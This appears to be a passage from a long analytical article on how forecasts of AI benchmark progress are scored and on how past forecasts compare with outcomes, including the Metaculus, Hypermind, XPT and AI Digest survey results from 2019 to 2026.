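Metaculus's crowd forecast is on average much better than most individual ones, so many of its tournament questions begin with a hidden period, during which nobody can see it. To get people to forecast during this period, the organiser can also make it count for a fixed share of a question's coverage, which measures how long someone had a forecast in place. If that share is 50%, anyone who makes no forecast during the hidden period can reach at most 50% coverage, however short the period was.

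On a question like the Humanity's Last Exam one, with four hidden days and 284 open ones, each hidden day would then count 71 times as much as a later day. This mattered a good deal in tournaments before March 2024, because Metaculus divided the prize money in proportion to coverage times e^score. A forecaster with half the coverage got half the weight. Newer tournaments instead add up each forecaster's Peer scores, counting skipped questions as zero.

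A spot score taken when the hidden period ends is simpler. Forecasters have nothing on the site to copy until that moment, and copying afterwards can't improve their scores. Metaculus used this design in the summer of 2024 to compare bots with professionals. It opened each question to the bots for 24 hours, counted only the last forecast and hid each group's forecasts from the other during that time.

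Even when a site hides its crowd forecast, forecasters may be able to see one elsewhere. Manifold had a public market on the FrontierMath record for the end of 2025, so anyone forecasting the same number on another site could look at its prices.

### Why the weights have to be fixed in advance

If the scoring rule is proper, forecasters get their best expected score at every moment by reporting what they believe. This remains true when the scores from different moments are added up with weights chosen beforehand. If the weights depend on what happens, however, honest reporting may no longer give the best expected score.

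In the FAQ's example, a worker named Alex has a performance review this week. Alex has a 20% chance of failing it and being fired on the spot, and otherwise a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. An honest forecaster would put the chance of "fired this year" at 24% this week and 5% afterwards. A dishonest forecaster could instead enter 99% this week and 5% afterwards.

If the site averages scores only up to the day the question resolves, the first week's forecast counts 52 times as much when the answer is an early yes. If Alex fails the review, the question resolves yes after one week and that week is the whole average, whereas otherwise it is one week in 52.

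| Average runs until | Expected score, honest | Expected score, 99% in the first week |
|---|---|---|
| The day the question resolves | +36 | +68 |
| The scheduled closing date | +56 | +48 |

Exaggeration nearly doubles the expected score under the first method. With these weights, the forecast that maximizes the expected score would be about 93%. Metaculus uses the second method, which it calls score truncation. If a question resolves early, the remaining days count as zeros, so forecasters who were right sometimes complain that their scores are too small.

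Questions about AI records are prone to this problem because a record score can only rise. "Will any system pass 60% this year?" can resolve early only as a yes. A numeric question can have the same problem if its range has an open upper bound. If the range ends at 80 and a system scores 81 in May, the outcome is settled as "above the range" seven months early.

Leaderboards can favour optimists for a related reason. Metaculus imagines a tournament of 100 questions, each asking whether something will happen within ten years and each with a 20% chance of resolving yes. After one year, about two questions will have resolved, both yes, and someone who put 50% on everything will be ahead of someone who correctly put 20%. The second forecaster takes the lead only when the remaining questions resolve no at the end of the ten years. Metaculus left out questions that had resolved early when it compared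 bots with professionals. A table of AI forecasters compiled mid-year from the thresholds AI has already crossed needs the same treatment.

Spot scores avoid the weighting problem because they count the forecast at only one moment, but the organiser must still announce that moment beforehand. AI Digest asked on Metaculus what the FrontierMath record would be at the end of 2025. The combined forecast was 65.7% when there were 15 forecasters and 42.4% when there were 22. The result was 40.7%, so an organiser who chose the scoring date after seeing it could report a miss of either 25 percentage points or less than two.

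### When a model comes out in the middle of a survey

A survey has a single scoring date only if everyone answers on the same day. The 2025 AI Digest survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, so its lead times to the end of 2025 ranged from 345 to 396 days. That difference would normally matter little, but OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24% on FrontierMath, about three weeks into the survey, so later respondents could take that result into account.

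According to Epoch AI, the median forecast before the announcement was around 30% below the final result, and the median afterwards was around 10% above it. These must be percentage points, because Binksmith and colleagues found that o3's 24% already exceeded the earlier median. The medians were therefore roughly 11% and 51%, compared with a result of 40.7%.

The median of all the answers was 40%, which was almost exactly right because the survey pooled a group whose forecasts were far too low with a group whose forecasts were somewhat too high. If the survey had closed before Christmas, or if more people had waited until January to answer, the pooled median would have been different even with no change in anyone's beliefs about AI.

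The news may not explain the whole 40-point gap, since different people answered before and after it.

The later group's forecasts were too high for at least two reasons. Epoch AI's analyst, who predicted in May 2025 that the record would clearly pass 50% by December, admits reading too much into o3's sudden jump. The switch from OpenAI's figure to the lower scores from Epoch AI's runs also increased the error.

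Even people who answered on the same day could start from different record scores. The organisers updated the reference scores several weeks after launch, and some respondents reasoned from a SWE-bench Verified record of 55% while others had seen o3's 71.7%. For Cybench, the survey gave the record as 35% because the organisers didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Forecasters who relied on the survey's figure were in effect forecasting from an earlier date than the one on the form.

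Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a similar case from the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. In separate questions, panelists forecast the longest time horizon that any model would reach at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, and when a model would reach eight hours at that success rate.

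| Group | Median for the end of 2026 | Median year for eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and 18 minutes below the experts'.

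The experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours implies a doubling about every seven months from the 1.5-hour baseline. If the new figure is the baseline, it implies almost no further progress in nearly eight months. The forecast was fairly cautious on 20 April and would have been very odd on 9 May, but the institute's summary gives only one median per group for the whole period.

An attentive panellist could have anticipated this, because Anthropic had published other results for Mythos Preview on 7 April, before the survey opened. METR warns that its measurements take at least one or two weeks and that publication can come much later. In May it listed three recent models, including GPT-5.5, that still had no published horizon. The official baseline can therefore already be out of date when a survey starts.

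An organiser can easily remedy this by recording the time of every answer and publishing the medians before and after any major release, as Binksmith and colleagues did. Inviting everyone to revise their answers on a final day would be better still, because it would separate the effect of the news from the effect of who answered late.

### Which design suits which purpose

Spot scores are better than time averages for comparing forecasters, because everyone has the same lead time and roughly the same public information, and people with little time to update their forecasts aren't at a disadvantage. They are also better for measuring how far ahead people can predict. A time average over the 288 days of the Humanity's Last Exam question mixes lead times from 288 days down to zero, so a good average might come from foresight in March or from reading leaderboards in November.

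Early spot scores give forecasters no reason to keep a forecast current after the scoring date. A laboratory that uses the crowd's forecast to decide when to tighten security needs today's forecast to be good, but a contest that stopped scoring in March won't reward anyone for fixing it. Time-averaged scores reward forecasters for updating. They also reward the person who notices an important release first, which is a useful skill even if it differs from predicting the release. A single early spot score is also noisy, since an announcement the next morning can ruin a sensible forecast.

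An organiser can publish both from the same data. If a record of how well people predicted AI progress includes only one number, it should be a spot score with the lead time beside it.

### Scoring the same question on several dates

Scoring a question at several fixed dates shows how quickly errors grow with lead time. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* takes up to 101 snapshots of the Metaculus crowd's forecast on each resolved question. It plots each snapshot's Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no), against the time remaining. It also calculates the score a perfectly calibrated crowd would expect, which helps distinguish hard questions from bad forecasts.

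A plot of scores against lead time can mislead if the questions differ from one lead time to another. Only long-running questions have forecasts from a year ahead, and these questions may be easier or harder than short ones. A fair comparison uses the same questions at every lead time.

For a frontier score, the shape of the curve can also suggest what went wrong. In the earlier example, record-setting releases come at random, four a year on average, and each adds 0.45 logits. The table shows the uncertainty in that score and the extra error from misjudging the yearly pace by 0.6 logits, both at each lead time.

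| Lead time | Chance of no new record | Standard deviation from random releases | Error from misjudging the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 5% | 0.78 logits | 0.45 logits |
| 6 months | 14% | 0.64 logits | 0.30 logits |
| 3 months | 37% | 0.45 logits | 0.15 logits |
| 1 month | 72% | 0.26 logits | 0.05 logits |

Forecast errors caused by luck with release dates grow with the square root of the lead time, while errors caused by misjudging the pace of progress grow in direct proportion to it. Errors that triple between three months and nine therefore point to a misjudged pace. At one month, repeating the current record is exactly right 72% of the time, so a forecaster deserves credit only for beating that.

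A late snapshot can include outdated forecasts, such as one that somebody entered in March and had forgotten by October. Asking people again at each date solves this. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a question about the scale of AI's impact by 2040 in mid-2025 and again about nine months later. It measured how opinions had changed by comparing the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times.

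Four snapshots of one question also count for much less than four separate questions, because a single surprising release can worsen all four scores. For questions repeated in its bot comparisons, Metaculus proposes a weight of 1 for the first instance, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. By that rule, four snapshots would count as about two questions.

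## How did forecasts made from 2019 to 2022 turn out?

Between 2019 and 2022, people made several large sets of benchmark forecasts that can now be checked against results. The forecasts are dated, because GPT-3 didn't exist when the first questions were commissioned and AI has now nearly solved some of the tests. But the forecasters committed to their forecasts months or years in advance, so nobody can adjust them to fit what happened.

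### The Metaculus questions of 2019

In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money. They covered benchmark records, computing power, the number of research papers on various topics, and economic indicators such as Alphabet's market value. Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. It graded Metaculus's combined forecast at the time each question closed, four months to two years before the answer.

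The AI forecasts had an average log score of 0.70, where a flat forecast scores 0, and about 70% of them scored above 0. They beat chance only narrowly compared with all numeric questions on Metaculus, which averaged 2.17. Scores did not get worse at longer lead times or better with more forecasters.

Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. These errors offset each other, so the forecasts showed no overall bias across the 69 questions. Some of the overestimates had little to do with AI. For example, the crowd expected the best graphics card in January 2022 to give about three times as much performance per dollar as it did. That forecast was probably too high because shortages and cryptocurrency mining had pushed up prices.

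Of the 69 questions, 32 were about benchmarks. Fifteen of those results fell in the fastest quarter of the forecast distribution, compared with about eight expected from well-calibrated forecasts. Seven fell in the slowest quarter and ten in the middle half, where 16 were expected. The forecasts were therefore too narrow and underestimated progress. But most of the benchmarks came up two or three times with different dates, so the 32 results amount to far fewer than 32 independent tests.

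COCO, a test of detecting objects in images, shows how this happened. When the question closed in early 2021, the middle half of the forecast ran only from 57.3 to 57.6, effectively predicting no change by June. About a month later, a better system raised the record to 58.7. The forecast missed by only about a point, but it was so narrow that its log score was −2.6.

Predicting no change sometimes scored very well. The average log score on the 32 benchmark questions was 0.79, but nearly all of it came from four questions on which the record hardly moved and the crowd had put a sharp peak of probability close to the existing record. The average for the other 28 was 0.04, almost the same as a flat forecast would have scored.

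In late 2019 and early 2020, Metaculus had also asked some of its top forecasters, along with AI safety experts, a smaller series of AI questions. On the 11 numeric questions that resolved, Open Philanthropy found an average log score of 1.77, much better than in the larger tournament, and no sign of bias. Eleven questions are too few to analyze the benchmark questions separately.

### Metaculus checks its own record

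In March 2023, an outside analysis described the site's yes-or-no forecasts about AI as "near chance". Metaculus replied with a review of all its resolved AI questions. Lower scores are better in this table:

| Forecast | Brier score, 64 yes-or-no questions | CRPS, 88 numeric questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

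The baseline is 50% on every yes-or-no question and a flat forecast on every numeric one. Metaculus rescaled each numeric range to run from 0 to 1, so the crowd's CRPS of about 0.1 is about a tenth of the range. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to people with good records and then makes the result more extreme. This helped on yes-or-no questions but not on numeric ones. According to one of the review's authors, the crowd had been overconfident on its worst numeric questions, and making the forecasts more extreme worsened the problem.

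The critic's figure was a Brier score of 0.237, from a small subset of the questions. Metaculus was right that 0.207 on the full set is better than chance, and its simulations showed that even a perfectly calibrated crowd would have done worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. But a flat forecast is a weak baseline for numeric questions. When the question is about a frontier score, a flat forecast can put much of its probability on scores below the current record, which are already ruled out. The review doesn't compare the crowd with a "no change" forecast, which would have been a harder test. It also mixes benchmarks with questions about funding, laws and company strategy, so we can't use it to judge how well the crowd predicted benchmark scores.

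A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions found weak evidence that Metaculus users had expected faster progress than occurred, so it wasn't obvious at the time that forecasters expected too little of AI.

### Four benchmarks in June 2022

A contest that opened a month later changed this impression. Jacob Steinhardt's research group asked forecasters on Hypermind to predict the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two were the language benchmarks MATH and MMLU. The others were Something Something v2, which tests whether a system can recognize actions in videos, and a version of the image test CIFAR-10 that measures accuracy on pictures an adversary has subtly altered to cause mistakes.

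| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

The results on MATH and MMLU were far into the upper tail of the forecast distributions. Progress was slower than forecast only on CIFAR-10, the one benchmark related to safety, and Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying.

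The MATH record was 6.9% when the contest began. Forecasters expected it to rise by about 0.7 logits in the first year, and it rose by 2.6. The first-year miss was so large partly by luck, because the new result came out on the day used to score the forecast. But that timing doesn't explain the errors in the forecasts for later years. The same forecasters had predicted 52% for June 2025, and the record almost reached that level three years early.

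DeepMind's Gopher model had already passed the MMLU forecast for June 2022 six months early, scoring 60.0% in December 2021. Its Chinchilla model reached 67.5% in March 2022.

Steinhardt had not expected such rapid progress either. In 2021 he said publicly that the progress the crowd forecast on MATH was surprisingly fast, and he thought that most machine-learning researchers would have forecast even lower scores. One researcher had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was far beyond what models could do. However, none of these researchers had recorded a forecast in advance, so the claim that experts did worse than the crowd in the first year is only an impression.

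### The second round

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own quantiles for June 2023, after an hour's exercise with his research group. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* gives these for MATH:

- 10th percentile: 55%
- 33rd percentile: 66%
- Median: 73%
- 80th percentile: 84%
- 90th percentile: 90%

For MMLU, his 25th percentile was 77%, his median 82% and his 75th percentile 89%.

Steinhardt started his MMLU forecast from existing models. Chinchilla held the record, but Google's Minerva, the model behind the jump on MATH, scored 75.0% on scientific and mathematical subjects, compared with Chinchilla's 54.9%. Those subjects make up 19 of the benchmark's 57, so a model with the strengths of both would gain 20.1 × 19/57, or 6.7 points, over Chinchilla and score 74.2% overall. Steinhardt gave a 65% chance that somebody would build one within the year. He expected other improvements to add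 a few more points, and compared the total with the past trend, which pointed to a slightly higher score.

The results were 69.6% on MATH, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 66th percentile of his forecast. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts of the same date were very similar but slightly higher. Steinhardt's review, *AI forecasting two years in*, ranks the crowd marginally ahead of him.

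Hypermind's forecasters missed again on MMLU. When Steinhardt made his forecast, their median was 72.5%, below the 74.2% he had worked out from existing models. He said publicly that their median seemed too low. They had another month to revise it, until 14 August, but the result was still far outside their distribution. On MATH their median was 64.1%, about five points too low, but the result was within their range. One participant wondered whether Hypermind's figures for 2023 still included forecasts entered in 2021 and never updated. The same participant recalled that the site displayed the current record next to the question, which may have lowered the forecasts of poorly informed participants.

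Steinhardt also checked whether his forecasts had been right for the reasons he expected. OpenAI's GPT-4 set the record on MMLU, and a specially trained version of it set the record on MATH. He attributed about 11 points of the MATH gain to GPT-4 being larger, better trained and trained on more data, and about 8 to further training on its own correct step-by-step solutions. He had foreseen most of these sources of improvement and their rough sizes, but had forgotten that newer models are usually trained on more data as well as being larger. On MMLU, he had correctly expected general improvements in language models to matter most.

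Metaculus ran its own copies of the questions, with rules meant to match Hypermind's. On *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*, the last forecast for 2023 had a median of 86.6%, almost exactly the result. By then GPT-4's score had been public for months, so forecasters only had to predict that nobody would beat it. The forecasts from July 2022 are better evidence of foresight because they were made almost a year ahead.

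### What is known about 2024 and 2025

Steinhardt's published reviews cover only the first two dates. Metaculus's copy of the MATH question was still unresolved in October 2025, after its scheduled date.

However, a record can't fall, so later forecasts can be checked against earlier results. The result for June 2023 was 69.6%, so the record for June 2024 must have been at least that high. A separate question in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) resolved at 94.8% at the start of 2025. If that result also meets the contest's rules, the answer for June 2025 is at least 94.8%.

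| Date | Hypermind's 2021 forecast for MATH | Record |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2024 | 31% | at least 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% |

The 2021 forecasts were too low by at least 38 points on every date. The four errors are linked, because a forecaster who underestimates the first jump will usually be too low on every later date.

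The Metaculus crowd did much better with one more year of information. According to *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, its July 2022 medians for MATH were 83% for 2024 and 88% for 2025. The 2025 median was at least seven points too low. So close to the ceiling, that error meant the best system failed on fewer than half as many problems as the crowd expected.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

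From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which people with opposing views on global risks made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and last revised their forecasts on 31 October. Participants were rewarded for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

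By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Three of those were about benchmarks: MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts. A fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what happened:

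| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Participants answered numeric questions with percentiles, such as the 5th, 50th and 95th, rather than entering these probabilities directly. An analyst can join the percentiles into a CDF and subtract its value at the actual score from 100% to get the chance of a score at least that high. For example, the experts' median for MATH in 2024 was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. If a straight line joins the two, a score of 90% falls at the 80th percentile, so the chance of scoring at least 90% is 20%. The Olympiad question works the same way, with years in place of scores.

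On this reading, 9.3% puts the MATH result at about the superforecasters' 91st percentile. That is high in their range but not clearly outside a 90% interval, which would leave 5% of the probability above it. A group's figure also depends on how the analyst combines its members' forecasts.

Superforecasters had started out much lower on MATH. In the first stage, their 95th percentile for 2024 was only 55%, which the record passed in 2023. Minerva's result came out around when those forecasts were due, and some participants probably hadn't heard of it. By the later stages, at least one cited the Hypermind contest as a warning against underestimating progress. The tournament's final forecasts are not an independent repeat of that contest, because people had already seen its first result.

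A crowd also overestimated a score on QuALITY. Metaculus' *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (2022) asked about the benchmark's harder questions. The answer at the start of 2025 was 69.7, below the crowd's last median of 80.6 and its 25th percentile of 71.4. This is compatible with the tournament's result even if the two questions measured the same thing, because tournament participants stopped revising their forecasts in October 2022, while Metaculus users could keep raising theirs for two more years.

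### Why "no change" did so well

Across all 38 questions, individual participants did not beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change method, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

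These results don't show that "no change" is a good way to forecast benchmarks, because most of the 38 questions were about other subjects, including nuclear weapons, bioweapons and renewable energy. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. On some of the others, forecasters expected change that didn't come. For example, the median superforecaster expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer.

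On MATH, the same assumption of no change would have given a forecast of 50.3% in October 2022, and the record was 19 points higher eight months later. The errors of a "no change" forecast grow with lead time on benchmarks that laboratories are working on. The method does better on benchmarks that people have abandoned. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in the Open Philanthropy set, the record was 90.94 in both June 2021 and February 2023. The crowd's median forecast for the later date had been 91.85.

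Trend extrapolation is a stronger alternative to human forecasts, but its success on the 38 questions has the same limitation. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes that success partly to the number of questions about quantities that changed slowly and continued their trends. For MATH in June 2023, the human forecasts were much closer to the actual result than a straight line through the past records.

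Superforecasters and experts had nearly identical accuracy over the whole set of questions, which covered a mix of subjects, but experts gave each of the four AI outcomes more than twice the probability that superforecasters did.

### Why were the forecasts so low?

Weak incentives may partly explain the errors in the Hypermind contest. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for four years of questions, and 60 to 70 people took part, so the average payout was about $20 per person per question. But Steinhardt paid the forecasting group Samotsvety around $2,500 for a single forecast of the MATH score in 2026, and that forecast was also much too low. The Metaculus tournament had prize money too, and its forecasts scored worse than the site's average.

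Hypermind's software limited how wide forecasts could be, which could explain some of the miss on MMLU, as Eli Lifland suggested, but not the miss on MATH.

The lack of data explains more of why the MATH forecasts were too low. In mid-2021, the only results came from a specially trained GPT-2 and from GPT-3, and both scored very low. The MATH paper had reported that scores rose very slowly with model size, and that substantial progress would need better methods as well as bigger models. This was correct, but forecasters seem to have given too little probability to both arriving within a year. One commenter on Steinhardt's results argued, admittedly with hindsight, that so few attempts justified a much wider distribution, with more than a 5% chance of a score as high as 80%. There was already a precedent for such a rapid rise. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the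 record had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release.

Minerva combined several better methods. Google had trained it on a large amount of mathematical text and had it write out its reasoning before answering. It also solved each problem many times and gave the most common answer, which alone added almost 17 points. Without that step it would have scored about 33%, still 20 points above the forecast. The rise on MATH was about 12 times the typical first improvement in Erdil and Sevilla's model, in which fewer than one in a hundred improvements would be that large. A sensible forecaster in 2021 could therefore have considered a result near 50% unlikely, though not as unlikely as the Hypermind crowd did.

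Gopher and Chinchilla had already passed the MMLU forecast before Minerva, so Minerva can't explain that miss. Hypermind's forecasters were too low on MMLU a second time, and Minerva can't explain that either, because by then they knew about all three models. The second miss looks more like a failure to use public information, since the Metaculus crowd had the same information and did well.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that machine-learning researchers improved their calibration by the second year of the contest, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. The evidence is weaker than this suggests. The researchers' first-year "forecasts" were Steinhardt's recollections of informal conversations, while those from the second year were written forecasts by Steinhardt and the experts in the tournament, so both the people and the method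 changed. Steinhardt also suspects that experts who register forecasts are better than average. The tournament didn't ask about 2023, so he judged its two groups by comparing their forecasts for 2024 with what Metaculus users expected in August 2023.

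## How did forecasts for the end of 2025 and for 2026 turn out?

Crowd forecasts from 2019 to 2022 mostly underestimated AI scores on MATH and MMLU. Forecasts for the end of 2025 were much closer, and several were too high. Forecasts for the end of 2026 can't be settled until 31 December, but some are already too low because the record scores have passed them.

### The AI 2025 survey

The 421 respondents to the AI 2025 survey forecast what the best score on each of five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025. The table gives their medians and the outcomes from Epoch AI's analysis, with o3's announced scores in brackets. The last column gives the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the outcome.

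| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |

The respondents weren't typical of the public or of AI researchers. Most found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. About 73% had professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less.

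On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast missed by about 10 points on average. Predicting no change from the starting score would have missed by about 40. The median forecast's advantage was smallest on SWE-bench Verified, where the forecast was 7 points too high and the starting score, o3's announced result, was 9 points too low.

The OSWorld result also passed the human baseline. Binksmith and colleagues had told respondents that computer science students completed 72.4% of the tasks, and the best AI system finished the year at 72.6%. The median respondent had expected AI to close most, but not all, of the gap with the students.

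### Fast where people expected slow

Percentage points make it hard to compare progress on benchmarks that started at different levels, so the next table converts the expected and actual gains into logits. It leaves out RE-Bench, which isn't scored as a percentage, and FrontierMath, where o3 changed the starting score halfway through the survey.

| Benchmark | Expected gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
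| SWE-bench Verified | 1.8 logits | 1.2 logits |
| OSWorld | 1.5 logits | 2.1 logits |
| Cybench | 1.1 logits | 2.1 logits |

Of the three benchmarks, respondents expected progress to be fastest on SWE-bench Verified and slowest on Cybench, but it was slowest on SWE-bench Verified and about the fastest on Cybench. Using better starting scores changes the comparison somewhat. Measured from o1's overlooked score of 45%, the expected gain on Cybench was 0.7 logits and the actual gain was 1.7. Measured from o3's 71.7%, the expected gain on SWE-bench Verified was 1.1 logits, less than on OSWorld, and the actual gain was 0.5. With either set of starting scores, progress was slower than expected on SWE-bench Verified and faster than expected on Cybench.

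A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts. According to Epoch AI, many said that the benchmark looked hard, without extrapolating from past scores or explaining how they got from its difficulty to a number. Many also expected companies to hide high scores, which didn't happen.

Respondents gave three reasons for expecting a score near 90% on SWE-bench Verified: coding tasks suit reasoning models, companies were working hard to raise their scores on this benchmark, and scores tend to rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. The third reason is weaker than it sounds, because a score of 72% is usually past the steepest point of a logistic curve. Epoch AI's analyst considers all three reasons broadly right, finds it slightly puzzling that the score stopped at 81%, and thinks forecasters as a group shouldn't change their views much because of this miss.

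Forecasts for OSWorld varied widely because people disagreed about what made it difficult. Optimists thought the obstacles were engineering problems that more staff time would solve, while pessimists thought the tasks required models to understand screenshots, which they did poorly. The analyst thinks the pessimists overstated the need for this, because a system can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface, though few people probably knew that when they answered.

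On RE-Bench, people who forecast 1.2 or more argued that companies would optimise for such tasks, and that the tasks suited reasoning models and gave fast feedback. Those who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2 relied more on past rates of improvement, though they didn't all extrapolate from the same data. People below 0.9 gave little explanation, and one called the forecast a naive guess. The result was 1.13, in the middle range, where most people had considered a trend.

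The analyst also misjudged FrontierMath, by assuming that models would solve its problems in order of difficulty. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level. On that assumption, a model that could do most of the graduate problems might have scored around 75%, which the analyst had thought a reasonable forecast. But a model can guess the answers to some of the hard problems from an informal argument, so the difficulty labels were a poor guide to which problems it would solve.

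### The width of the intervals

Of the 684 valid intervals on the five benchmarks, 557 (81.4%) contained the outcome, very close to the intended 80%. But the intervals all cover the same five outcomes, so this is a much smaller test than one with 684 separate outcomes. The 85.8% figure for OSWorld is also uncertain, because it may refer to the outcome before it was revised.

The same people's intervals were too narrow when they forecast the combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion, which only 64 of 111 intervals contained. Part of the problem was that the starting figure of $4.7 billion included OpenAI's revenue from August instead of December. But even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

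Forecasters overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2%, and the outcome was about 0.6%. So they were less accurate about AI's effects on the world than about benchmarks, for which they had more data to extrapolate.

### Other forecasts for 2025

AI Digest asked the same five benchmark questions on Metaculus, where between 8 and 15 people had answered each one by February 2025.

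| Benchmark | Survey median | Metaculus median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 89.3% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 70.3% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 65.7% | 40.7% |

The Metaculus forecasters expected more progress than the survey's respondents on every benchmark, which made them more accurate on Cybench and OSWorld and less accurate on the other three. Their forecast for FrontierMath was 25 points too high, and the outcome was well below their interquartile range of 52.0 to 78.5. Unlike the survey's early respondents, all the Metaculus forecasters could have known about o3, and they seem to have given its jump in score even more weight than the late respondents did.

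*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, also forecast too high a score on SWE-bench Verified. In the scenario, the best score rises from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The actual record by then was 74.5%, set by Claude Opus 4.1, so the score had risen by less than a fifth of the expected gain. At the end of the year, the record was still four points below 85%.

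AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress across all its quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the project averaged within categories first. Averaging all 15 directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The scenario has no forecasts for the benchmarks that the project now follows, except for coding time horizons, because the others didn't exist when the project wrote the scenario.

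The grade for the forecast of METR's time horizon depends on which version we use. The 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the project's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the project's published curve, which contained an error.

Ajeya Cotra finished third in the AI 2025 survey despite overestimating nearly every benchmark. The one clear exception was FrontierMath, whose record jumped when OpenAI announced o3 a week after Cotra registered the forecasts on 13 December 2024. Three members of the AI Futures Project also did well overall but did worst on benchmarks they overestimated. AI Futures Project reports that Jonas Vollmer, who came tenth, did worst on SWE-bench Verified, while Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench. All three gained on Cybench, which most participants underestimated.

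### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

The AI Futures Project and AI Digest repeated the survey for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. They don't appear to have published the median forecasts, but Manifold opened markets on several of the same questions. Cotra published a separate set of forecasts in mid-January, all for the end of 2026.

The first forecast was a median of 169 for the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, up from 154. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, five points above the median with seven weeks left in the year. Five points is about four months of progress at the growth rate Cotra had used, 15.5 points a year.

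Changes in the index may account for some of the difference. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a value of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, while the November newsletter gives it 169. If Epoch AI's estimates for all the leading models have risen by three points, Claude Fable 5.2 would be at about 171 on the earlier scale, and the forecast would be only two points too low.

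From the index, Cotra derived a forecast of 80% to 85% on FrontierMath Tiers 1-3. The record had reached 94% by September, so the best system failed on about one problem in seventeen, compared with one in five at the low end of the forecast. Epoch AI's corrections in June helped raise the record.

### A time horizon that outgrew its forecast

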